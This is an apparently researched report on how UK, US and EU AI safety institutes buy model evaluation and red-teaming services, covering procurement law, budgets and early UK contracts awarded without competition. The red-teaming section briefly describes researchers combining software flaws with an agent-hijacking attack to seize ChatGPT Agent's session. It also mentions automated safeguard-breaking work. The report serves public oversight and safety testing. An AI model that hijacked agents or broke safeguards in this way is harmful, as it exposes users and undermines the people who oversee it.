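# Government AI safety institutes as buyers of commercial evaluation and red-teaming services

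## What the institutes buy and the rules they buy under

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Governments set up the first ones in late 2023, and the larger institutes pay outside suppliers for part of the work, including sets of test tasks, specialists who try to break a model's safeguards, models of how misuse might unfold, computing services and research staff. The sums are small by the standards of government technology spending, but they matter to the few firms and non-profits that specialize in testing AI models, because their other obvious customers are the companies that make the models.

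Most of the publicly recorded purchases come from three buyers: the UK AI Security Institute, the US testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the European Commission's AI Office.

### The three buyers

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and built it out of a task force that had started work earlier that year. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are abbreviated as AISI. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it has no legal existence apart from the department. No statute gives it powers, and it cannot order a developer to hand over a model. It depends on developers' consent and has had a fair amount of it. On its website, for example, it offers recruits "priority access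 to top models" and announces a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

The US centre also dates from 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It sits within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be industry's main contact in government for testing (NIST, 2025). By autumn 2026 it had a third name, given in the title of NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre had no statute of its own in June 2026, when the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This creates uncertainty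 for suppliers, because a cabinet secretary can reshape the centre by announcement. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

The US centre cannot compel tests either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies for a framework that would let developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quoted the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Two members of the House introduced a bill on 10 November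 that would make reviews compulsory. But according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would conduct the reviews and the Commerce Department would write the regulations, so the centre might gain little even if the bill passed.

The European AI Office can compel providers to open their models to evaluation. The Commission created the Office by a decision of January 2024, within the directorate-general that handles digital policy, and the EU's AI Act made it the supervisor of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the law or to investigate a systemic risk, and the Commission may demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover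 or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The same article lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

All three buy through their parent bodies. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), an award notice for work the UK institute wanted, lists the contracting authority as "DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial", a purchasing office that DSIT shares with the energy department. American purchases appear under NIST and European ones under the Commission. Searching a procurement register for the institutes as buyers will therefore miss some purchases.

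### Evaluations, red teaming and uplift studies

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with set tasks and a scoring method. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested the hacking skills of leading closed models and of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Such comparisons require many tasks of graded difficulty and scoring that is consistent across models. Writing the tasks takes subject expertise, so a government might want to buy test suites.

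Red teaming is less structured than evaluation. People or software deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, using any line of attack that looks promising. The US centre did this with OpenAI and Anthropic, in partnership with the UK institute, and NIST credits the work with concrete security fixes at both companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's researchers had combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent. In about half of their attempts, they could take control of the computer session that ChatGPT Agent was using. A buyer of red teaming pays mostly for the time of skilled attackers. If they find little, the model may be sturdy or the team may be weak, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

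A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and set them tasks that covered the stages of making a biological threat. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Researchers can use this design to test whether access to a model changes what a person achieves, which they can't learn by testing the model alone. But it requires recruitment, supervision, ethical review and enough participants to detect a small effect. The term also has a civilian use, and the uplift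 studies on offer in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* measure gains in productivity.

### What stays in-house

The institutes also do all of this work themselves. The UK institute has, by its own count, more than 100 technical staff, and it has its own computing resources. In the United States, the same NIST recruitment notice lists in-house projects that include manual and automated red teaming of AI agents, tests of skill in cyber attack, chemistry and biology, and statistical checks on whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. NIST gave federal hiring, guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits as examples of ways to take part, but did not mention selling services. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

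Institutes have the strongest reason to keep the testing of unreleased models in-house. Developers frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, under agreements with the government. A contractor is not a party to those agreements and has no automatic right to the model. The need to handle dangerous or classified material is another reason to keep work in-house.

Suppliers can do much of the rest without access to an unreleased system. They can write test tasks, build a risk model (an estimate of how a capability might lead to harm, and how often), recruit participants for an experiment or provide cloud computing. But the institutes and their suppliers do not divide the work cleanly by type. DSIT's notice of July 2025 describes a partner to help the UK institute deliver "high quality research and evaluations", which nearly describes the institute's own work.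 The institutes seem to buy when they are short of staff or specialist skills, and sometimes because a contract is quicker to arrange than a civil service post.

### Contracts, grants, research agreements and access agreements

News reports and press releases use words such as "partnership" for at least four kinds of arrangement, only one of which is a purchase.

Under a paid contract, the government buys a service and can enforce the terms if the supplier fails to deliver. Procurement law applies, with some exemptions.

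A grant supports research that the recipient has usually proposed. The government does not receive a service for its own use, and procurement law mostly does not apply. The UK institute runs a grants programme alongside its purchases. The same university group or non-profit could hold both a grant from the institute and a contract with DSIT, and the two would appear in different records.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), an American federal laboratory and an outside party share a research project. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but the law forbids it to pay the partner. In March 2026 the centre signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owner wants to keep private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as evaluating systems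 even when the model, the data or the test itself must stay confidential. A software firm might gain reputation and know-how from such a project, but it gets no revenue from NIST.

Voluntary access agreements are made with model developers, who supply the models to be tested. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. Headlines about "testing agreements" with large technology companies usually refer to these agreements, which are not evidence of demand for commercial testers.

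Two other NIST arrangements can be mistaken for purchasing. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reported that NIST's AI Consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations by the spring of 2026, and that membership is open to those that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. A company that sells evaluations might therefore, as a member, give NIST something close to what it would like to sell. The centre also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. NIST describes the memorandum as support for AI evaluation during federal procurement, which means checking AI products that agencies may use rather than buying evaluations from a supplier.

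### Buying routes in the UK

The Procurement Act 2023 covers British procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025. Earlier ones fall under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which put an EU directive into British law. The 2015 Regulations also still apply to new contracts placed under a supplier list that was set up under them.

The full rules apply to central government service contracts worth £135,018 or more, including VAT. This threshold took effect in January 2026, down from £139,688 in the previous two years. Smaller contracts carry lighter duties, mainly to publish basic details of those worth £12,000 or more. A department planning a larger contract has several procurement routes.

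In a **direct award**, the buyer picks a supplier without a competition, and needs a legal ground to do so. Schedule 5 of the Act lists the grounds, which include extreme urgency, the development of a prototype, and there being only one supplier able to do the job, because it holds exclusive rights or for technical reasons. The 2015 Regulations had a similar list. DSIT used the technical ground in January 2026 for a four-year contract with the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) justifies the award by an absence of competition and "the lack of reasonable alternatives". The department makes this judgement itself, and a rival who disagrees can challenge it in the High Court, though that costs money.

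**Call-off from a dynamic purchasing system.** Crown Commercial Service, a central buying agency, set up a list of AI suppliers with the reference RM6200. Suppliers can apply to join for as long as the list runs, and the agency checks that they meet basic conditions. A department filters the list by the kind of service it needs, invites every supplier in that category to bid, allows at least ten days, scores the bids and signs a contract, known as a call-off, with the winner. Only firms on the list are invited, so others may not hear of the purchase until the award notice comes out. Because RM6200 dates from the time of the 2015 Regulations, DSIT filled in an old-style form for the UK institute's research partner in July 2025, more than four months after the new Act took effect.

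In an **open tender**, the buyer publishes the requirement and anyone may bid. The buyer can divide the work into lots, each with its own contract, so a small specialist can compete for one lot without staffing the whole project.

Schedule 2 of the Act exempts contracts for research and development services whose results are meant to benefit the public. In 2026, for example, DSIT relied on this exemption for up to eight contracts to develop AI tutoring tools, in a programme unrelated to the UK institute. The department still held an informal competition that borrowed elements of the Act. It also warned, in its *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, that its notices would omit some of the information that the regulations normally require. An institute that publishes much of its research could plausibly use the exemption for many contracts.

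The Act brought in numbered notices, which replaced the older forms (F03 was the award notice). Four of them matter here.

| Notice | When the buyer publishes it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| UK4, tender | At the start of a competition | The requirement, the timetable, how the buyer will judge bids |
| UK5, transparency | Before a direct award | The chosen supplier and the legal ground |
| UK6, contract award | After the decision and before signature; it normally opens a pause of at least eight working days for challenges | The winner, the value, the number of bids |
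| UK7, contract details | Within 30 days of signature, in most cases | The signed value, the dates and, above £5 million, performance indicators |

### Buying routes in the United States

A federal agency often starts by publishing a non-binding sources-sought notice to find out which firms could do a certain job. Firms reply with a description of their skills and past work, and the agency uses the replies to decide how to buy and whether to reserve the contract for small businesses. Many of these notices never lead to a contract, so a notice is evidence only of interest.

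If the agency goes ahead with a fairly small or standard purchase, it issues a request for quotation. It compares the quotations and sends an order to the firm it picks. Legally, the order is the offer, not the quotation, and the contract forms when the firm accepts the order or starts work. Simplified rules generally apply to purchases up to $350,000, a limit that rose from $250,000 in October 2025. The limit is much higher for commercial services. Larger or more complicated jobs call for a request for proposals, with formal offers and usually some negotiation. An agency may also buy from a single source, but its contracting officer must then explain in writing why no other firm would do. After the award, the supplier and the amount appear in public federal spending data.

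### The European route

The Commission buys under the Financial Regulation, the law on how the EU's institutions spend their budget (last recast in 2024), rather than under the directives that govern national buyers. In an open procedure, it publishes a contract notice and the full specification across the EU and allows about a month for tenders. A committee rejects bidders that the law excludes, for example for fraud or unpaid taxes, and those that lack the financial or professional capacity. It scores the remaining tenders against the published criteria, usually a mix of quality and price. The Commission then tells the losing bidders why they lost, waits for a short standstill period, signs the contract and publishes an award notice. If the tender is divided into lots, each goes through this process separately, so one can fail for lack of an acceptable bid while the others go ahead. The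 AI Office used this procedure for its €9 million tender for outside help with AI safety.

The procedure is slow and requires a lot of paperwork, but the specification is published before the contract is awarded. That is very useful to people who study this market, because the specifications for British call-offs and small American orders are rarely public.

### What a notice can show

DSIT's award notice for the research partner is among the most informative of these records. It gives the winner (Rethink Priorities UK, a small or medium-sized enterprise), the contract date, the value (£5 million) and the weights the department used (70 per cent for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value). It also lists 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, which is enough to show that suppliers wanted the work.

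The department held a competition among listed suppliers for this contract, as is clear from the 18 bids recorded on the form and the explanation that the contract is a call-off from RM6200. However, the form's procedure box describes it as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition". Any tally of competitive and uncompetitive awards that relies on that box alone will miscount contracts like this one as direct awards.

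The notice has no list of deliverables or end date, and it omits the names, prices and scores of the 17 losing bidders. It also doesn't explain why the final value was double the department's first estimate of £2.5 million.

DSIT may not pay the full £5 million. The value in a notice is usually the most the buyer may spend, and the buyer can spend much less. British departments publish monthly lists of payments above £25,000, but these give the supplier and the amount without identifying the contract, so they reveal little about spending on any one contract when a supplier has several. American spending data are more useful here because they separate the money an agency has committed from the most it could commit.

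The records contain almost no information about the quality of the work. The notice for the Centre for AI Measurement includes performance indicators, which the Act requires for a contract of that size. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total. A supplier could meet those targets with poor work, and the published figures would not show it.

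## The institutes' budgets and how much can reach suppliers

An institute's budget limits what it can spend with suppliers but is a poor guide to how much they will get, because outside testers compete for what is left after staff, computing and research grants. The British and American figures are also hard to compare, because the best-known British figure is a lump sum and most of the American ones cover a single year.

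### The UK institute's £360 million

The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the UK institute had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and roughly 100 employees. The article described it as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind, which include institutes in Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore.

The article does not give the period that the £360 million covers. The institute was less than three years old at the time, so if the whole sum was for those years, it had at least £120 million a year. If the sum includes money promised for later years, the annual figure is much lower. A costing of the US centre by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests the lower figure. It describes a budget of $84 million a year (about £63 million) as comparable to those of peer organisations, and it names the UK institute as a peer when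 it compares staffing. At that rate, £360 million would last between five and six years. This is a rough inference from a passing remark, but £63 million a year fits an institute of 100 people better than £120 million does.

Pay probably takes less than half of the British institute's budget, even at the lower figure of £63 million. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000, so 100 people on the top rate would cost £14.5 million in salaries. For American staff, the Institute for Progress multiplies salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. The same multiplier would bring the British cost to about £26 million, leaving about £37 million for everything else. The headcount of 100 may be too low, because the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone.

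Testing firms may receive much less than £37 million a year, because computing or the grants programme could take up most of the remainder. The £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK equals 1.4 per cent of the £360 million. DSIT's monthly payment lists don't show clearly where the rest goes, because the department pays the institute's bills along with its own. A payment to a cloud company, for example, could be for either.

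### The US centre in fiscal 2026

The American figures are smaller and easier to trace. NIST (2025) requested no programme increases for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

In the statement explaining the spending act, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Of that, "up to" $10 million was for expanding the work through the centre. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given the centre less without breaching the instruction, although press reports said the centre "will receive" that amount.

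NIST's own baseline for the centre is slightly higher. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts it at $11.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* also lists $56.0 million for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026, $1 million more than the minimum. NIST may have added $1 million from its general research money, or the $10 million may have been for expansion, on top of a small existing budget. The difference is too small to matter much to a supplier.

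The Institute for Progress estimates the centre's resources in fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026 and is intended partly to create evaluation tools and test models and their safeguards. About a third of the centre's money for fiscal 2026 was therefore temporary. Unless something replaces the loan, the centre could have less to spend in fiscal 2027 even if Congress keeps its appropriation the same.

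### The request for fiscal 2027

The Trump administration has asked Congress for a much larger budget for fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal put the request at $28.0 million, while *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, puts it at $27 million. Both sources start from the $11.0 million baseline, and their figures differ because they treat one small item differently.

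NIST wants to raise its AI budget by $17.0 million, to $73.0 million. It would spend $16.053 million of the increase on expanding the centre. The other $0.947 million would adjust the whole existing AI budget, mostly for inflation. Adding only the expansion to the centre's current budget gives $27 million, and adding both gives $28 million. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since the centre accounts for about a fifth of NIST's AI budget and would be unlikely to get the entire adjustment.

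According to the House committee's paper, about $11 million of the $16 million would go toward evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The paper gives no figure for how much of either sum would go to contractors.

This is the only programme increase in NIST's request, which would cut most of the agency's other research. Funding for its laboratory programmes would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, with quantum science losing $28.0 million and biotechnology $19.0 million. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House spending bill, would leave the laboratories $725.4 million after local projects, slightly less than the request. Its paragraphs on NIST name no sum for the centre, but the $10 million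 for fiscal 2026 also appeared in an explanatory statement rather than in the bill, so the omission is weak evidence of the House's intentions. Because the laboratory total would fall under both proposals, a larger centre would mean deeper cuts elsewhere at NIST.

Congress had not enacted any of this by late November 2026. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing to debate and amend the Senate's draft of the bill that funds NIST. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported later that month that the two parties had not agreed on the overall totals.

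A separate bill from the House science committee could make the centre more secure by putting it into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the centre would receive that money only if Congress later appropriated it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

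| Fiscal year | Amount for the US centre | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | $10 million across both years | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Maximum in the statement explaining the spending act |
| 2026 | $11.0 million | NIST's baseline |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28.0 million | Administration's request, not enacted |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Proposed authorisation, not enacted |

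Some organisations that might benefit from a larger budget are lobbying for one. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to House appropriators to ask for more money for NIST and the centre. The letter's signatories included FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and tests models, and the software company Workday. They made a general case for public testing and did not ask for a share of the money to go to outside suppliers.

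### What remains for suppliers

The Institute for Progress estimated the centre's needs by listing the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the centre, working out the staff required for each and adding other costs. It put the cost at $26 million a year for a limited version of the centre and $84 million for one able to do everything on the list.

The method is useful here because it separates staff costs from purchases. It starts with salaries, benefits and overheads, then adds 10 per cent of that base for contracts and grants combined and 8 per cent for computing. Contracts and grants therefore make up about 8.5 per cent of the total. The table applies these proportions to four possible budgets, in millions of dollars.

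| Annual budget | Staff and overheads | Computing | Contracts and grants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 (NIST's 2026 baseline) | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 15 (2026 with the loan) | 12.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 27 (2027 request) | 22.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 84 (the think tank's full version) | 71.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

On these assumptions, the centre had a little over $1 million for contracts and grants in fiscal 2026, enough to support perhaps one or two small specialist teams. Even the $84 million version of the centre would have only about $7 million, roughly the value of the UK institute's single contract with its research partner.

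These are a think tank's planning assumptions, and the centre's actual spending may be quite different. An agency that struggles to hire might employ fewer people and buy more. NIST's request gives some reason to think the share for purchases could be higher. It includes 34 new AI posts, which the agency expects to equal 25 full-time staff in the first year. The Institute for Progress allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, the new staff would cost roughly $9 million in the first year and $12 million once all the posts were filled, out of a $16 million increase. The remaining $4 million to $7 million is well above what the think tank's percentages imply, although it would have to cover computing and grants as well as contracts.

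The same calculation for NIST's existing AI staff supports the same conclusion. The agency counts 82 full-time staff on AI in fiscal 2026, who would cost about $29 million of the $56.0 million budget, leaving nearly half for other things. But NIST's AI work is much broader than the centre's, and the remainder could include university grants and laboratory equipment unrelated to testing frontier models.

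Some of the money for outside work may never reach a commercial tester. Computing budgets go largely to cloud providers and hardware makers. The Institute for Progress expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with other agencies, such as the Energy Department, which already have the expertise. It also suggests that other agencies could pay the centre for evaluations. That would make the centre a competitor to the firms hoping to sell to those agencies.

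Demand for new tests could also be uneven. In the think tank's plan, engineers build most of the test suites early on and later move to running them, because a finished suite can last for years. If so, a supplier might sell a suite once and then wait a long time for the next order. But that lifespan looks optimistic for tests of frontier models. A test that every new model passes can't distinguish between them, so someone has to write a harder one. Fast progress in AI could therefore bring suppliers repeat business, unless the institutes write the replacements themselves.

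In Europe, suppliers have a more direct figure because the AI Office's €9 million tender is money for outside help. They don't have to guess what share of a general budget might reach them.

### Late budgets and short contracts

Suppliers need to know how long funding will last before they hire staff for a government contract, but the US centre often cannot tell them. The fiscal 2026 spending package reached the president on 22 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). Until then, agencies had been working under a temporary funding law due to expire on 30 January, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

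NIST can't spend its appropriation as soon as the act is signed. It first drafts a spending plan, which the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review. Congress then approves the plan, and NIST receives the funds. The fiscal 2026 act required these plans within 45 days, or by roughly mid-March. The timeline that Gates and Szakal presented on 16 June showed NIST's plan under review by the executive branch. If it was still under review that day, NIST had three and a half months of the fiscal year left and no final spending plan.

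These delays matter less because NIST does not have to spend all of its research money by 30 September. It carried $81.0 million of unspent research funds into fiscal 2026, and the House bill would likewise make its fiscal 2027 research money available until spent. A contract that slips from August to November can therefore still go ahead, and the centre does not face the end-of-year rush common in agencies whose funds expire.

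The larger problem for suppliers is uncertainty about the following year. An agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet provided, so it often signs for one year and adds options for later years. The agency can decline to use those options, so a firm that hires a virologist or a security researcher for a three-year programme may have only one year of guaranteed income.

Temporary spending laws add to the problem because they usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate and bar new projects. The one passed for the start of fiscal 2027 funded military construction until 11 December and presumably covered NIST too. By late November the White House was seeking exceptions for the next one. While NIST is funded this way, the centre can't count on its proposed $16 million expansion, and any contract that depends on that money will probably have to wait.

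NIST has some room to act without a new appropriation. The Institute for Progress says that about 70 per cent of the agency's research account is flexible, and that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses that could help. But the act for fiscal 2026 restricts how far agencies can move money between programmes without congressional approval. One-off money would also be better suited to buying a test suite than to funding a standing team of red-teamers, who need to be paid every year.

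British departments can plan further ahead because the Treasury sets their budgets for several years at a time, although Parliament still approves the money annually. DSIT's four-year contract for the Centre for AI Measurement shows that it can make longer commitments. A multi-year budget does not oblige it to offer the institute's suppliers long contracts, and it may prefer short ones when the models, and the tests they need, change every few months.

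## UK contracts awarded without competition

The UK institute's early contracts with outside testers lasted weeks, and DSIT chose many of the suppliers without a competition. At least ten directly awarded contracts for the institute, together worth about £3.3 million, began between 1 January and 9 February 2024.

### Pattern Labs and Turing Innovations

Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular, started work for the institute on 1 February 2024. DSIT hired it for cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice. Contracts Finder (2024), a public register of British government contracts, lists the original award as £195,434. On 8 April the department raised the value to £293,151 and moved the end date to 25 April.

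The higher figure works out at about £24,400 a week over the twelve weeks from 1 February to 25 April. That would pay for nearly five of the institute's own researchers on the top salary of £145,000, using the Institute for Progress's allowance for overheads. DSIT did not publish the size of the Pattern Labs team or a list of what it had to deliver. The price is hard to judge without the team size, because it would be high for three people but low for eight.

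Turing Innovations is the trading arm of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. DSIT hired it for red teaming with human experts from 9 February, initially for £107,166.82 (Contracts Finder, 2024). An extension to 21 May raised the value to £160,750.23, or about £11,000 a week. The original contract was worth roughly £128,600 with VAT, below the £139,688 threshold then in force for the full procurement rules. The extension took it over that threshold, and DSIT published a second notice on Find a Tender, the register for larger contracts. Find a Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* records a single tender. DSIT relied on regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which applies where "competition is absent for technical reasons".

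Both extensions added exactly 50 per cent to the price. So did the extension for Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit that was writing suites of test tasks, whose contract rose from £155,011.76 to £232,517.64, according to Contracts Finder (2024). Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, had a contract priced in dollars, which also rose by 50 per cent. Its entry in Contracts Finder (2024) gives both the old and new end dates, which show that the contract grew from eight weeks to twelve. DSIT therefore paid Gryphon the same weekly rate for the extra time, and probably did the same with Pattern Labs.

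The law may also explain why DSIT increased the value of all four contracts by 50 per cent. Regulation 72 of the 2015 Regulations let a buyer add necessary services to a contract without a new procurement in some circumstances, as long as the increase was no more than 50 per cent of the original value. DSIT did not cite this rule in the notices.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce's partners

DSIT was already awarding contracts without competition before the institute existed. In September 2023, the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), announced its first partners: ARC Evals (now METR), Redwood Research, RAND, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. At the end of October, the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, put the number of partners at 11 in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The new partners were OpenMined, Advai,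 Apollo Research, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific.

Contract notices can be traced for three of the 11: Trail of Bits, Faculty and Gryphon. Their contracts between July 2023 and April 2024 were worth about £2.8 million in total.

Trail of Bits had three contracts in 2023 to develop evaluations of cyber capabilities. The first, worth £164,700, began on 24 July and lasted four weeks (Contracts Finder, 2023). It started more than six weeks before the taskforce announced that it and the firm were "kicking off a deep collaboration". The second, worth £88,000, began in September and lasted two weeks (Contracts Finder, 2023). The third, worth £406,100, ran for six weeks and ended two days before the Bletchley summit. In January 2024 the firm started a fourth contract, to evaluate models' safety guardrails.

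Faculty, a London AI company, received more than any other partner. Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) lists its first contract at £487,325. Its second contract, worth £1,054,475, is the largest of the early direct awards. It covered models that handle more than text, an automated system for breaking safeguards, the obfuscation of biological data, and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim). Contracts Finder (2024) lists a 13-week term for this contract, so it cost about £81,000 a week.

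The other eight partners may have worked unpaid, under grants or under contracts too small to leave a clear record. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the taskforce on secondment, and Computer Weekly reported that Apollo would help the taskforce understand the loss of human control over AI systems. It is unclear from either arrangement whether the government paid for a service, and a partnership announcement is poor evidence that it did, even when the partner sells evaluations.

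### Whether "technical reasons" fits the field

Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) allowed a buyer to award a contract directly to a supplier only if no other supplier could provide the service. The buyer also had to show that no reasonable alternative or substitute existed and that it had not removed competition by artificially narrowing its requirements. Courts read such exemptions strictly and expect the buyer to prove that it qualifies.

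The Procurement Act 2023 has much the same test, but without the explicit condition about artificial narrowing. DSIT quoted the Act's test in Find a Tender (2025) when it hired the National Physical Laboratory to help write guidance on AI governance.

A shortage of suppliers is not enough to meet either version of the exemption, because if three firms can do the work, the department can ask all three for a price. The exemption would fit a firm that already owned a private set of hacking tasks the institute wanted to run, or that had tools nobody else could reproduce in time. DSIT may have had reasons like these, but it didn't publish them. Nine of its notices from 2023 and 2024 gave the same explanation almost word for word, with only the supplier's name changed. DSIT justified contracts with Faculty and Trail of Bits, signed within two weeks of each other in September 2023, by saying that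 each firm had a "unique capability".

The early 2024 contracts overlap enough to cast doubt on the explanation. The table shows the final published values for the eight suppliers that can be named.

| Supplier | Work | Dates in 2024 | Value | Per week |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safety guardrails | 1 Jan to 1 Apr | £255,600 | £19,700 |
| Rethink Priorities | Suites of test tasks | 8 Jan to 29 Mar | £232,518 | £20,100 |
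| Faculty | Breaking safeguards, biology, phishing and other research | 11 Jan to 11 Apr | £1,054,475 | £81,100 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | 15 Jan to 8 Apr | £392,487 | £32,700 |
| Prolific | Recruitment and platform for a human uplift study | 24 Jan to 11 Mar | £220,000 | £32,800 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards, advice | 1 Feb to 25 Apr | £293,151 | £24,400 |
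| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations of models with tools | 5 Feb to 1 Apr | £235,084 | £29,400 |
| Turing Innovations | Red teaming with human experts | 9 Feb to 21 May | £160,750 | £11,000 |

Four suppliers were working on safeguards or red teaming at the same time, and DSIT described each as the only one that could provide its services. *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (Find a Tender, 2024) describes Pattern Labs as the only possible supplier of cyber evaluation, months after Trail of Bits had developed cyber evaluations for the taskforce. There also seem to have been several suppliers in biology. FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, had an evaluation contract (Find a Tender, 2024), while DSIT made a separate direct award of £289,800 for automated benchmarking and identifying "red line" knowledge in biology (Contracts Finder, 2024). A similar benchmarking contract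 was worth £148,897.17 after an extension (Contracts Finder, 2024).

These jobs could differ more than their short descriptions suggest. Testing a guardrail with software differs from asking specialists to talk a model into helping them. But a firm that is good at one could plausibly have bid for the other, and DSIT would have found out by inviting bids.

The department did consult suppliers later. In early 2025, it invited them to a meeting about the institute's needs in chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, red teaming and safeguards, autonomous systems and several other fields, according to Find a Tender. *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)*, a 2024 notice on Find a Tender, had described Rethink Priorities as the only possible author of the task suites. In 2025, its British arm beat 17 other bidders to become the institute's research partner. The market had probably grown in the intervening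 18 months, but it's unlikely to have grown from one capable supplier to 18.

DSIT was still using the exemption on technical grounds in October 2025, when it hired SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on AI risk management, to review the institute's own methods of assessing risk. Find a Tender (2025) lists one tender and a price of £63,542.92. This is the least convincing use of the exemption. Engineers and insurers have assessed risk professionally for decades, and such a review doesn't obviously depend on a tool that only one organisation owns. The legal question is whether a reasonable alternative existed. SaferAI may well have been the best choice, since few people know both risk assessment and frontier AI, but that alone would not justify the exemption. The contract was also far below the threshold for the full rules, so DSIT did not need the exemption.

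In each of the nine earlier notices, DSIT also ticked a box to indicate that the purchase "falls outside the scope of application of the regulations". It is unclear why, since a purchase outside the regulations needs no exemption under regulation 32. DSIT may have meant the research and development exemption, since it gave all nine contracts a research and development code. Under the 2015 Regulations, that exemption did not apply if the buyer paid the whole cost and kept the benefits for its own use, so it would probably not cover a confidential test suite.

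### Speed, scarce skills and secrecy

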